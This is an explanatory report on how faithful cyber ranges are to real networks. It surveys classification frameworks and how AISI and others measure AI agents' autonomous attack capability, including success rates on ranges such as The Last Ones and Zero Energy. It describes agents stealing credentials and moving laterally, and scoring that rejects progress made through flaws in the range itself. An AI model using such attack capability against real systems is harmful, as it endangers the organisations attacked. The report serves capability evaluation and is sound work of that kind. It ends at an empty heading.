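# Defining and measuring the fidelity of cyber ranges

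## What is a cyber range, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or imitated machines where people or AI agents can practise, test or measure attack and defence without harming anyone's working systems. The name comes from the shooting range, as Davis and Magrath explain in *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (2013), a review of about thirty such facilities from Australia's defence science organisation. *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the environment as legal as well as safe. Much of what a trainee does there would be a crime on a stranger's network. Researchers tend to say "testbed" for a similar environment built mainly for experiments.

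Armed forces were early users of cyber ranges. In 2002 the US Air Force ran an exercise called Black Demon, in which staff defended a simulated network against the National Security Agency and other Air Force squadrons. Companies also test security products on ranges, and universities use them for teaching. More recently, governments have begun to use ranges to evaluate AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, builds its own ranges.

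Davis and Magrath give two reasons not to use a real network. An attack may break services that people depend on, and nobody fully controls a working network, so nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions. A separate network solves both problems, but builders have usually made ranges small and simple to save money, and Davis and Magrath doubt that results from them carry over to the real world. They recall a complaint from the planners of the National Cyber Range, a large US military project, that foreign attackers could try out their tools on real American networks with real users, while American staff had only small stand-alone networks.

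### An office of twenty machines

An imagined firm of land surveyors introduces the vocabulary. The firm has twelve surveyors, one administrator and a network of twenty machines, called hosts. Twelve hosts are the surveyors' computers. Two, a web server and a mail server, can be reached from the internet. Four hold the shared files, the accounts database, the backups and the directory service, which is the central database of users, machines, groups and permissions (in most organisations, Microsoft's Active Directory). The remaining two are the administrator's workstation and a machine that collects logs. Each of these four groups has its own subnet. Hosts on the same subnet reach each other directly, while traffic between subnets passes through a router or firewall that can block it.

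Every surveyor has an account, a record in the directory that identifies her to the machines. Permissions determine what an account can do, and hers allow her to open project files but not the payroll. She proves that the account is hers with a credential, such as a password, key or token. Programs have accounts too. The nightly backup runs under one that can read every file, because it has to copy them all.

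Security people divide an intrusion into stages. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists several, including initial access (the first foothold), credential access (obtaining credentials that widen the intruder's reach) and lateral movement (moving to other machines). At the surveyors' office, an intruder might get into even a laptop with no valuable files, find a credential artifact there (a password, key, token or session trace that someone left behind), and use it to sign in to the file server.

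The firm's defensive tooling consists of endpoint protection, log monitoring, and the people or agents who act on their reports. Endpoint protection is software on each host that blocks or reports suspicious programs. Log monitoring gathers records of sign-ins and other events from all the hosts in one place, where a person or program looks for unusual activity, such as the backup account signing in at noon from a surveyor's laptop.

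### Simulation, emulation, overlay and hybrid ranges

Suppose the firm now wants a range that resembles its office. It could build one in four ways.

A simulation replaces the real software with a model of its behaviour. The office becomes a program with twenty entries, each listing a host's properties, and the program's rules determine whether an attack succeeds. A simulation needs little hardware and is easy to scale up. Davis and Magrath describe one commercial appliance that imitates hundreds of thousands of hosts in a single box. But an intruder can only exploit flaws that the modeller thought to include, and the rules may be wrong. One influential simulator from 1999 decided the outcome of each attack from a classification of threats and protections that, according to Davis and Magrath, had not been validated.

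An emulation runs the real operating systems and applications, either on dedicated hardware or on virtual machines, which are complete computers that run as software on a larger one. For the surveyors this means twenty virtual machines, each with the same Windows or Linux version as the computer it copies, including any flaws in that software. Davis and Magrath found that the hardware makes emulations expensive at large scale, though virtual machines reduce the cost.

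An overlay runs tests on the firm's own working network, using a layer of software to separate test traffic from ordinary traffic. It offers real hardware at real scale without the cost of a second network, but the experimenter cannot control conditions on the underlying network, so the same test may give different results on different days. Overlays are a borderline case of a cyber range because their isolation is only as good as that layer of software.

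Most large ranges could reasonably combine these methods into a hybrid. LARIAT, a US testbed with roots in 1997, runs real applications but imitates their users with Markov models, one per job role, in which the probability of the next action depends on the current one. Another US project ran four full virtual machines beside a fifth that imitated up to 1,024 shallow hosts. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, connects emulated energy systems to physical devices in its laboratories. The surveyors might emulate their servers and simulate the outside internet.

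### Testing an AI agent on a range

An AI agent here is a language model with tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose its next action on its own. Evaluators also test agents on puzzles that each isolate one skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that these puzzles do not measure whether a model can sustain a real attack, which chains dozens of steps across many hosts. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 hosts on four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

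The evaluator first decides where the agent starts and what it is told about the task. On The Last Ones, the agent already has access to the network. On Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December 2026, the agent controlled a Linux machine with network access but had no credentials for the company's accounts, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and it received no hints. Internet access was off throughout, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. What the agent is told can greatly affect its success rate. *RangeFactory* (2026), a paper on building large numbers of ranges, tested the model Kimi K3 at three levels of information about the task, and the model reached the final objective in 15.4% of runs at the lowest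 level and 55.7% at the highest.

An evaluation also sets a budget for each run. *RangeFactory* allowed 300 turns and one hour. AISI counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and stops a run on The Last Ones at 100 million. Scores depend on these limits. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still making progress as it approached the limit. The cost of the same token budget also varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

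Few agents finish a hard range, so evaluators also record how far each one gets. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Such averages help compare models that never finish, but AISI warns that they do not show whether a stalled agent lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Evaluators also need to check how an agent made its progress. In the benchmark *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the agent leaves markers on the machines it reaches, and the scorer rejects any that arrived through the software hosting the range instead of through the imitated network.

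Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so AISI repeats its runs, but ten runs is a small sample. If an agent succeeds in three of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, yet its true rate could still be as low as 76% by the same method. More runs would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show how an agent performs on other networks, because every run attacks the same one. *RangeFactory* instead runs each model once per condition on each of 1,148 ranges (287 attack chains, each in four network settings).

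An evaluation also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. *RangeFactory* counts refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures, and reruns any test spoiled by the infrastructure. On Zero Energy, an infrastructure fault cut short one run of an older model, GPT-6 Astra, and AISI reported success in all 11 completed runs.

### Faithful to what, and in which respects?

Fidelity is how closely a range matches a stated real system, or a population of systems, in stated respects. A claim that a range is "high-fidelity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system or population being matched and the respects that count.

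Whether a cyber range is faithful depends on which real networks it is compared with. An emulation with the exact layout and software of a surveyors' office may be an excellent copy of that office but a poor copy of a hospital, with its thousands of hosts and its medical devices. The Zero Energy range has the same problem. It imitates a company that keeps all its systems on its own premises, and Zorz quotes AISI's remark that such a network "is unusual today", since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. The range may resemble a few cautious research firms but not most employers. Anyone who calls it faithful has to name the reference population, the set of real networks it is meant to represent, and choosing that set is a separate problem.

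To call a range faithful, we need to specify in which respects. Suppose the surveyors' range has the right software on every host, but nobody works there: no one signs in, sends mail or opens a file. It would work well for testing whether an update breaks the accounts database. It could not show whether log monitoring would pick out an intruder among the day's ordinary work, because there is no ordinary work. In *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds*, a study of testbeds for industrial control systems, Ani, Watson and colleagues (2019) make the general point that a set-up can be valid for one objective and not for another.

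For the same reason, whether a range is emulated or simulated does not determine whether it is faithful. In 2007, researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated a network that produced no traffic, only the alerts an intrusion detector would have raised, including false alarms. They wanted to test tools that read alerts, so the missing traffic did not matter as long as the alerts were realistic.

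A statement about a cyber range's fidelity has to concern the network on which the test ran, but people sometimes describe only a design or a product for building ranges. The Zero Energy range, for example, was less secure in operation than in its design, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that should have been unreachable from their starting point.

AISI's conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a claim that includes all three terms. AISI infers from the model's success on The Last Ones that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. It notes that the range has no active defenders, no defensive tooling, and no penalty for setting off alerts, and it draws no conclusion about well-defended systems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with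 AISI's American counterpart, adds that the range contains an intentional attack path. Its weaknesses are planted, meaning that the builders put them in on purpose, whereas naturally occurring weaknesses come with the software or arise from ordinary administration.

A fidelity dimension is one respect in which a range can match or differ from reality. For an office network, the main dimensions are size and layout, software, accounts and permissions, the files and credential artifacts on each machine, user activity, defensive tooling, weaknesses, and how all of these change over time. Published frameworks divide the subject differently. A fidelity profile, which describes or scores each dimension separately, loses less information than a single overall number.

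### Realism, verification, validation and credibility

Realism is how real a range seems to the people who use it. The surveyors' range would convince visitors if it had a polished company website, staff photographs and holiday rotas, even if every account had the wrong permissions. An exact copy of a real office, on the other hand, can seem less real than it is. It may contain a server called "test-old-2" that nobody can explain, and a visitor might well take it for a builder's mistake.

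Verification checks that a range runs as its designers intended. The Zero Energy router is a failure of verification because the designers meant to keep the models away from internal services, but the network as built did not. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

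Validation checks that a range behaves like what it represents, and repairing the router would not have helped with that. Zero Energy would still have had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that real organisations accumulate. Emulation itself caused another gap, because a set of Windows protections worked badly on virtual machines nested inside other virtual machines and was switched off.

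Papers do not always distinguish verification from validation. *RangeFactory* describes its 1,148 ranges as "end-to-end validated", which appears to mean that each attack chain works from start to finish. That is verification, and it does not show whether the ranges resemble any real network.

Credibility is the belief that other people place in a range. Ani and colleagues, who drew on 41 articles and a workshop with 16 researchers and policy-makers, regard it as subjective because it depends on the observer. A sound building process adds to credibility only when the observer understands that process and its limits. If the builders of the surveyors' range took every software version from an inventory of the real office but never told the administrator, he would have no more reason to trust the range than if they had guessed the versions.

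## How have existing frameworks classified and rated fidelity?

People who classify cyber ranges have usually judged fidelity by how the range is built. They rate it high if the hosts run real operating systems and applications, and low if a program imitates them. A few frameworks instead break realism into components. In industrial control research, a review of 41 testbeds can also be used to count how many builders checked their work against anything.

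### Fidelity as a type of range

Davis and Magrath sort about thirty facilities into simulations, overlays and emulations, and assign a level of fidelity to each type. They rate simulations low and emulations high, partly because the experimenter in an emulation also controls the background traffic and the workload. A description of how a facility is built is enough to assign its level, without any measurement.

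This ranking mixes resemblance with repeatability. An overlay on a working network could rank first on resemblance alone, but Davis and Magrath put emulation above it, partly because overlay experiments are not always repeatable. Repeatability matters a great deal in a testbed, but a range can repeatedly produce the same unrealistic result. Researchers on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and water works, have tended to keep the two apart. Holm and colleagues reviewed 30 testbeds for these systems in 2015 and treated fidelity, repeatability, measurement accuracy and safe execution as four separate requirements, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021).

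The types are also hard to tell apart. Davis and Magrath classify LARIAT, the testbed that imitates users with Markov models, as a simulation, although its applications run natively. They classify Idaho National Laboratory's test bed as an emulation, although it consists of real devices, including seven substations and 61 miles of high-voltage transmission line. They could not tell from the literature how SIMTEX, the US Air Force system behind the Black Demon exercise, worked, but thought it was probably a complete simulation that might include some real hosts.

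*A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) later lists SIMTEX as a simulation without mentioning that doubt. Its summary table has a column for the method of experimentation, but the column gives no method for 21 of the 48 entries, mostly university and commercial ranges.

*Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (Ear, Remy and Xu, 2023) defines fidelity as the degree of exactness with which a range matches real systems and networks, and measures it by the average ratio of simulation to emulation. Pure simulation is rated low fidelity, a mixture medium and pure emulation high. An organisation specifies the range it wants using 22 attributes, including fidelity. A script then adds up weighted scores to recommend one of six reference architectures, distilled from 45 in the literature. The fidelity level therefore describes the range the organisation wants,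 and the finished range could fall short of it.

The ratio is difficult to apply. Suppose the land surveyors from the previous section emulate all twenty of their hosts and use one program to imitate 1,000 hosts on the outside internet. The ratio is 1 to 20, or 0.05, if they count programs and 1,000 to 20, or 50, if they count hosts, even though the imitated office is the same. Physical hardware also has no obvious place on the scale, although the first of the six reference architectures is purely physical.

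Ear and colleagues also point out a loss of fidelity that their ratio would not measure. A heavily managed range contains sensors for monitoring and administration, and the sensors' software and traffic can contaminate an experiment or an exam. Installing more sensors on emulated hosts would not change the ratio.

Other classification schemes have no fidelity level. *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies* (Lillemets et al., 2025) draws on 18 earlier taxonomies and reviews and 206 further studies to build a scheme with seven dimensions: scenario, environment, teaming, learning, monitoring, management and technology. The environment dimension includes the range's type, which can be simulation, emulation, hybrid, cyber-physical, hardware or federation (several linked ranges). Each range is supposed to have exactly one type, but a federation of emulated networks fits two. The environment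 dimension also covers whether a range can generate users, traffic, attacks and injected vulnerabilities. It doesn't cover how well the range generates them, so a good user generator is classified the same way as a script that opens the same web page every minute.

Lillemets and colleagues left out testbeds because the term had become too broad, and they left empirical validation of their taxonomy to future work. NIST hosts a 2023 guide to cyber ranges that gives no fidelity scores. This is reasonable in a general catalogue, because a score needs a reference population and the compilers cannot know which networks each reader has in mind.

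### Scores and checklists for separate components

Siaterlis and Genge came closer to a fidelity profile in 2014, when they compared nine industrial testbeds. They rated each from 1 to 3 on six characteristics: fidelity, repeatability, measurement accuracy, safety, cost effectiveness and coverage of several critical infrastructures. Cyber and physical aspects were sub-characteristics. Ani and colleagues object that Siaterlis and Genge compared their own work with other people's and gave no clear benchmarks for the ratings. The objection is serious because a second rater cannot check a score of 3 for fidelity without knowing what a testbed must do to receive it, and Siaterlis and Genge had a stake in the result.

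A much longer list of components comes from military training. Dobson, Podnar and colleagues (2017), in *R-EACTR*, worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose staff had delivered more than 125 exercises to over 8,000 US defence personnel since 2011. The name stands for "realistic" and five segments of an exercise: environment, adversary, communications, tactics and roles. Each segment divides into elements and sub-elements. The environment segment, for instance, has a physical, a virtual and a psychological element, and the virtual element has three sub-elements:

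- network, meaning the architecture, the infrastructure devices and the security applications
- access, meaning consoles, remote desktops and logins
- configurations, meaning software versions, patching and the degree of hardening under US military security guides

This framework has separate entries for versions and patching, whereas a type-based scheme puts a fully patched network and a poorly patched one in the same class.

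The framework has no rating scale. Planners go through the list with engineers and participants while they design an exercise, and weigh the cost of each detail against its benefit. The standard is whether participants find each segment realistic enough, and Dobson and colleagues believe that one neglected segment can spoil participants' impression of the whole exercise. This report calls that realism, not fidelity. Their evidence also concerns realism, and consists of after-action reports, participants' remarks and, from 2016, surveys after each exercise. One after-action report included a complaint that some tools in the exercise differed from those in real operations.

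Dobson and colleagues' case study is Cyber Forge 11, a September 2016 exercise for a 21-member Army team that defends networks. The virtual network had Windows Server 2008, Windows 7 and Ubuntu workstations, recent patches, a directory with hundreds of accounts, and simulated logins and email. The design also covered normal meals and the uniform of the day. They write that the network accurately represented a deployment to a joint base, but they offer no measurements from an actual base, such as how many accounts it has or how far behind its patches usually are.

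A more recent paper, *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), compares 11 environments for automated network defence. One is the paper's own system, in which language models propose changes to a network's configuration, apply them to an emulated network and test whether they stop a known attack. The comparison covers network type and four validation properties: whether defences are real device commands, whether the experimenter can rerun the same attack after a change and compare the outcomes, whether there is a check that legitimate traffic still gets through, and whether several defences can be stacked on one network to see how they interact.

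Only COHORT has all four properties, which is unsurprising because its builders chose them to describe what it adds. The properties are still more informative than a rating from 1 to 3, because other people could test for each one. But they mostly cover what an experimenter can do with an environment, and much less how closely it resembles a real organisation. The traffic check is a ping on the local network and one web request to the internet, which is far less than the traffic of a normal working day. Frydman and colleagues call their emulator high-fidelity because it runs real vendor firmware for the firewall, switch and router. They don't claim that their results carry over to Windows computers, so an office that runs on Windows would learn less from them.

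The last column of this table uses the fidelity dimensions introduced in the previous section.

| Framework | Unit rated | Scale | Evidence required | Dimensions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Magrath | Whole range | Three types, with fidelity attached to each | Description of the construction | Accounts, files, weaknesses, change over time |
| NIST-hosted guide (2023) | Whole range | No score | None | All, as far as scoring goes |
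| Ear and colleagues | A customer's requirement | Low, medium, high | Ratio of simulation to emulation | Accounts, files, user activity, weaknesses |
| Lillemets and colleagues | Whole range | Categories without levels | Published description | Accounts, files, change over time |
| Dobson and colleagues | Training exercise | Checklist without levels | Participants' feedback | Files, change over time |
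| Siaterlis and Genge | Industrial testbed | 1 to 3 on six characteristics | No clear benchmarks, according to Ani and colleagues | Accounts, files and user activity have no separate score |
| Ani and colleagues | Industrial testbed | Three stages of evaluation | Documented checks, preferably by outsiders | Accounts, files, user activity |
| Frydman and colleagues | Test environment | Supported, partial or absent on four properties | Rerun attacks and connectivity checks | Accounts, files, user activity |

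### How often builders check

Ani and colleagues define fidelity as the degree of correlation between a test's predictions and real-world observations, so claiming it requires observations from a real system. But they also say that the simulation approach typically determines the degree of fidelity, with physical equipment at the top and pure software at the bottom. A builder could therefore claim high fidelity by using physical equipment, without making any observations.

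Ani and colleagues describe a stricter evaluation process. It begins with verification and validation, and they expect validation often to involve people outside the project. The third stage, accreditation, is an official certification that a testbed is acceptable for a stated purpose. Each stage costs more than the last, and they note that a lack of reference data from real systems raises the cost further.

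Their appendix lists some form of evaluation or validation for 18 of the 41 testbeds and none for the other 23. Six of the 18 were checked against their builders' own requirements, which is verification. The designs of eight were compared with a standard or a reference model, two with earlier testbeds, and one with an architecture for which no reference was given. Only one testbed was compared with a real control system, and none reached accreditation.

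Ani and colleagues count comparison with a standard as validation, which seems generous because a standard describes how engineers ought to build a control system, and real plants depart from it. In the Purdue model, a widely used reference architecture, all traffic between a company's office and industrial networks passes through a buffer zone. Conti and colleagues report that real plants rarely follow this rule, mainly because it is difficult to implement or because the company gave too little attention to security when it built the plant. A testbed that follows the model is therefore more secure than many plants and, in that respect, less like them.

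Many of these builders claim fidelity without offering any such evidence. Seventeen of the 41 list fidelity as a characteristic of their testbed, more than list any other, and seven of those 17 report no evaluation. Builders who use physical equipment don't seem to evaluate their testbeds much more often. Five of the eight testbeds made entirely of real equipment have no reported evaluation, compared with five of the seven made entirely of software. These groups are too small to support a comparison, and some builders may have run checks that they never published. Even so, readers of the papers would often have only the type of testbed by which to judge its fidelity.

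### Does the type of a range fix its fidelity?

Davis and Magrath's types and the ratio of Ear and colleagues would both give their top rating to an emulation of the surveyors' office on twenty virtual machines, each with the right version of Windows or Linux, even if nobody ever signed in to them. The builder could use a script to name the accounts user01 to user13, give them all the same permissions and leave every documents folder empty. An intruder who reached the first laptop would then find no old spreadsheets, no trace of a colleague's session, and none of the odd permissions that build up in a real office. A simulation that took its accounts and permissions from an export of the firm's directory would match the office better in those two respects, even though it could not run Windows programs.

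A range's type is an unreliable guide even to its technical behaviour. Davis and Magrath describe an experiment in which researchers ran the same denial-of-service attack, which overloads a network, on a simulator and on two emulation testbeds, DETER and Emulab. The simulator gave different results from the emulations because it did not model the bottlenecks that form when real machines reach their limited capacity. The two emulations also produced different results from each other, although DETER's software derives from Emulab's. The researchers concluded that the outcome of such attacks can depend heavily on the exact hardware, software and configuration. A builder can also lower fidelity without changing the type, by putting so many virtual machines on one computer that they compete for resources. Davis and Magrath suggest about ten per physical machine as a reasonable compromise.

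The comparison by Frydman and colleagues also suggests that choosing an environment by type alone could lead to the one least suited to testing a defence. CyGIL, an emulation that trains automated attackers and has no defender, lacks all four validation properties. Two hybrids, CSLE and FARLAND, let an experimenter rerun an attack to test a defence, and the pure simulators get partial credit for this.

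Type is still worth reporting because a reader can often learn it from one paragraph of a paper, while judging the accounts and files takes access to the range and to data from a real organisation. Type also limits what can happen in a range, because a simulated host has only the flaws that its modeller included. Davis and Magrath point out that in LARIAT, by contrast, researchers can find and investigate vulnerabilities because the applications run natively. Frydman and colleagues add that a simulator cannot show the side effects of a real configuration change. Anyone testing whether an attacker can find a route that the builders did not foresee can therefore rule out a pure simulation before looking at anything else.

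The argument from cheapness is weaker, given that 21 entries in the table by Ukwandu and colleagues have no method and that there is confusion over SIMTEX. The argument from limits holds, but it only establishes a maximum fidelity, and only for the behaviour of software. A range can fall far below that maximum, as the office with empty folders does. The maximum may also be irrelevant to the range's purpose. For example, having no real hosts did no harm in the Rochester simulation that produced only intrusion alerts.

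It is unclear whether a range's type tends to go with its fidelity on the other dimensions. Builders who pay for real software may also take more care over accounts, files and users, which would make type a fair proxy for the rest. They may equally have spent the budget on the software and had little left over. We can't tell from these frameworks, because none scores the other dimensions separately from type on the same set of ranges. A study could have raters judge each range's accounts, files and user activity against a baseline without knowing its type, then compare their ratings with type. For now, it seems best to treat type as one entry in a fidelity profile, describing how the software behaves, and to rate the other dimensions separately.

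## Does measuring AI agents need a different kind of realism from training people?

For the most part, measuring AI agents does need a different kind of realism from training people. A training range works if people leave it better at their jobs, and a simplified network can sometimes achieve that better than a realistic one. A range for measuring AI agents has to produce results that support a claim about what the agents can do. How much fidelity this takes depends on the claim, and some claims need very little.

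### Training people

Training is useful only if people can use the skill outside the exercise. As Glas, Messmann and Pernul argue in *Complex yet attainable?* (2024), the tasks in an exercise should therefore resemble those trainees will face at work and have some of the same complexity.

But beginners often struggle in realistic exercises. Glas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainees felt bombarded with information, did not know how to tackle the problems and became frustrated. The usual remedies make an exercise less like real work. Trainers demonstrate the main tools at the start, put hints and study materials inside the range, and break the task into clear steps, then withdraw this help as trainees improve. They also give feedback during and after the exercise.

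Glas and colleagues built an exercise along these lines, in which trainees detect and respond to live attacks on an industrial network, and ran it ten times with a total of 89 novices. The participants gained knowledge and skills and found the exercise engaging, which suggests that beginners can cope with a realistic scenario if they get enough support. The results are weaker evidence that the realism helped, because comparing people before and after an exercise can't show whether a plainer network would have taught them as much.

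In 2012, Geoff Norman and two colleagues reviewed 24 studies of medical training that compared expensive, lifelike simulators with cheap, simple ones for teaching heart sounds, surgical techniques and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds produced better results than no training. The lifelike simulators had an average advantage of only 1% to 2% over the simple ones, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference between the two.

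If cyber training is similar, builders could save a lot of money by copying the decisions a defender has to make and leaving out most of the surrounding network. Cyber training may be less similar for experienced teams, who need to practice working under pressure and sorting out a confusing incident together. Pressure depends partly on realism, which may be why the R-EACTR planners included meals and uniforms.

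Hwang and Bush (2015), in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommend "tunable fidelity", which lets operators choose the fidelity of each part of the range. High-fidelity inputs are expensive, and a given event may not need them. For artificial traffic, a stub that returns the same fixed response to every request is enough to check that two systems connect. A replayer, which plays back recorded real traffic, suits tests of an intrusion detector but is poor for training, because a recording cannot respond to what the trainees do. Training usually needs simulators that model how users and systems behave, and these are difficult to build.

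The right settings also depend on the trainee. Hwang and Bush point out that commanders mainly need to see how an attack affects their operation, while network defenders need the detailed traces it leaves on the machines.

### What a measurement has to support

Hints and obvious routes can help a trainee learn, but they spoil a measurement of an AI agent because the agent no longer has to solve the whole task itself. An evaluator can also reuse one network to estimate an agent's success rate, because an agent normally starts each run with no memory of the last, whereas a trainee who repeats an exercise remembers the answers. The fidelity a measurement needs depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models, show that a model can do something, or predict what it would do elsewhere.

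Showing that model A is better than model B requires the least realism. Both models need to face the same network under the same rules, and the network should be difficult enough that they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. It doesn't have to closely resemble a real organisation's network, as long as it tests the skills being compared.

The ranking may not hold on a network that calls for other skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On tests of evading detection, however, the two were nearly level, at 52% and 51%.

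An evaluator needs only one genuine success to show that a model can do a task in some network. The parts of the range that matter to the task have to work as they do in reality, but the network doesn't have to be a common kind. If the task is to gain control of a directory service, the range needs a real directory service, and the evaluator has to check that the agent didn't succeed through a fault in the range. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because the agent might have succeeded with more time, better instructions or a different network.

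Predicting that a model would succeed in a particular kind of network, such as those of British hospitals or small accountancy firms, is much harder. It requires a reference population of networks and preferably several ranges that represent it, since any single network may be unusually easy or hard. The networks' defences matter as much as their weaknesses. Hwang and Bush add that a system's security depends on the adversary, so the prediction also has to specify the agent's budget and starting point.

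If a range is at least as hard as a given kind of real network in every relevant respect, an agent's success on the range is good evidence that it would succeed on those networks. But it's difficult to show that a range is at least as hard in every respect. For example, leaving out most of a company's machines makes a range harder by giving an agent fewer ways in, but easier by giving it less to search through.

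### Why AISI built its own ranges

AISI started with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. Ghanem explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that these puzzles are easy to mark automatically, and that public ones come with records of how long human players took to solve them.

But most of them use only Linux servers, and their networks are flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other. A quick scan shows an agent the whole layout. The puzzles have few false leads and rarely have good monitoring, although Ghanem would probably first want to check whether an agent can avoid detection. Solutions to public puzzles also tend to be online.

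AISI also looked at existing cyber ranges and found they weren't quite right for evaluating advanced AI. Some suited older AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, or tools that follow a fixed procedure. Most of the market is for training people, and Ghanem says that training ranges often allow an artificially narrow choice of actions. They exist to demonstrate a particular vulnerability and do little to confuse the player. An attacker in a real company has to explore without being caught, and may chain several weaknesses that lead nowhere.

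Ghanem doesn't name the ranges that AISI looked at, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was. His complaint about training ranges is plausible, though, because researchers recommend breaking tasks into clear steps for beginners. He also says that much of the reconnaissance in a real attack would be incredibly boring for puzzle players, but he wants it in an evaluation because some of the important differences between models and people probably lie there.

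He is also wary of ranges that software assembles from a stock of parts, because they tend to lack a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine describes another part of the network. AISI instead designs whole networks by hand and runs them as virtual machines on its own servers, which lets it use Windows, firewalls and monitoring tools. At the time of the talk, the ranges did not test whether an agent could trick staff into giving up their passwords.

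### What AISI's results support

Monitoring took longer to arrive than the rest of this plan. The table shows AISI's three best-documented ranges.

| Range | Imitated network | Planted route | Defences | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company with about 20 hosts | Yes | No active defenders or defensive tooling | 7 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control systems and ordinary IT | Yes | No active defenders or defensive tooling | 3 of 10 runs |
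| Zero Energy | Commercial research company | No | Automated controls, no security team | 12 of 12 runs |

In The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the task's 32 steps into nine milestones, including credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

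Progress on the range was fast. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026. A newer version of that model later completed it six times, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it three times. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts.

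Cooling Tower shows why failures are hard to interpret. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Within weeks, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, so it would have been wrong to treat the earlier failure as a limit on the model.

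These ranges support comparisons fairly well when the differences are large. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The order is believable, but TechInformed notes that the steps are not equal units of work, since later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. We therefore can't say that Kimi K3 is about a third of the way from GLM-5.2 to the leaders.

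Smaller differences are weak evidence that one model is more capable. If two models were equally able, a gap as large as six successes against three, in ten attempts each, would arise by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than those on its narrow tasks, because it has many more tasks than ranges.

Success rates also stop distinguishing models once they succeed every time. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the most capable models, and it spent five months on Zero Energy, which it expected to last longer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and now differ only in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful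 run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, nearly three times as long and about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The ranges are much better evidence of what a model can do. The Last Ones shows that several models can carry out a long attack from a foothold inside a network. Zero Energy shows more, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes nobody had deliberately placed there. The misconfigured router weakens the claim slightly. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for this kind of claim.

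The evidence is weakest for predictions about other networks. AISI's conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended companies is reasonable if it means that attacks on some such companies would succeed. A test on one network with a planted attack route cannot show that attacks on most of them would.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The first criterion is a prediction about a population of systems, so no single range could establish that a model meets it. AISI says that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating, and Thesis9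 reports that it relates its results to the second criterion.

The word "hardened" is hard to interpret even there. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, yet the same model beat AISI's hardened network. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or the two organisations may define the word differently. A stated reference population would help show which explanation is right.

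Outside its ranges, AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a cloud environment, and they found a misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps. AISI compares this to the skills that its ranges test. The result suggests that these skills also apply outside artificial networks, but finding flaws for a defender is easier than attacking a company whose staff are trying to stop the attack.

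### What is different about an AI subject?

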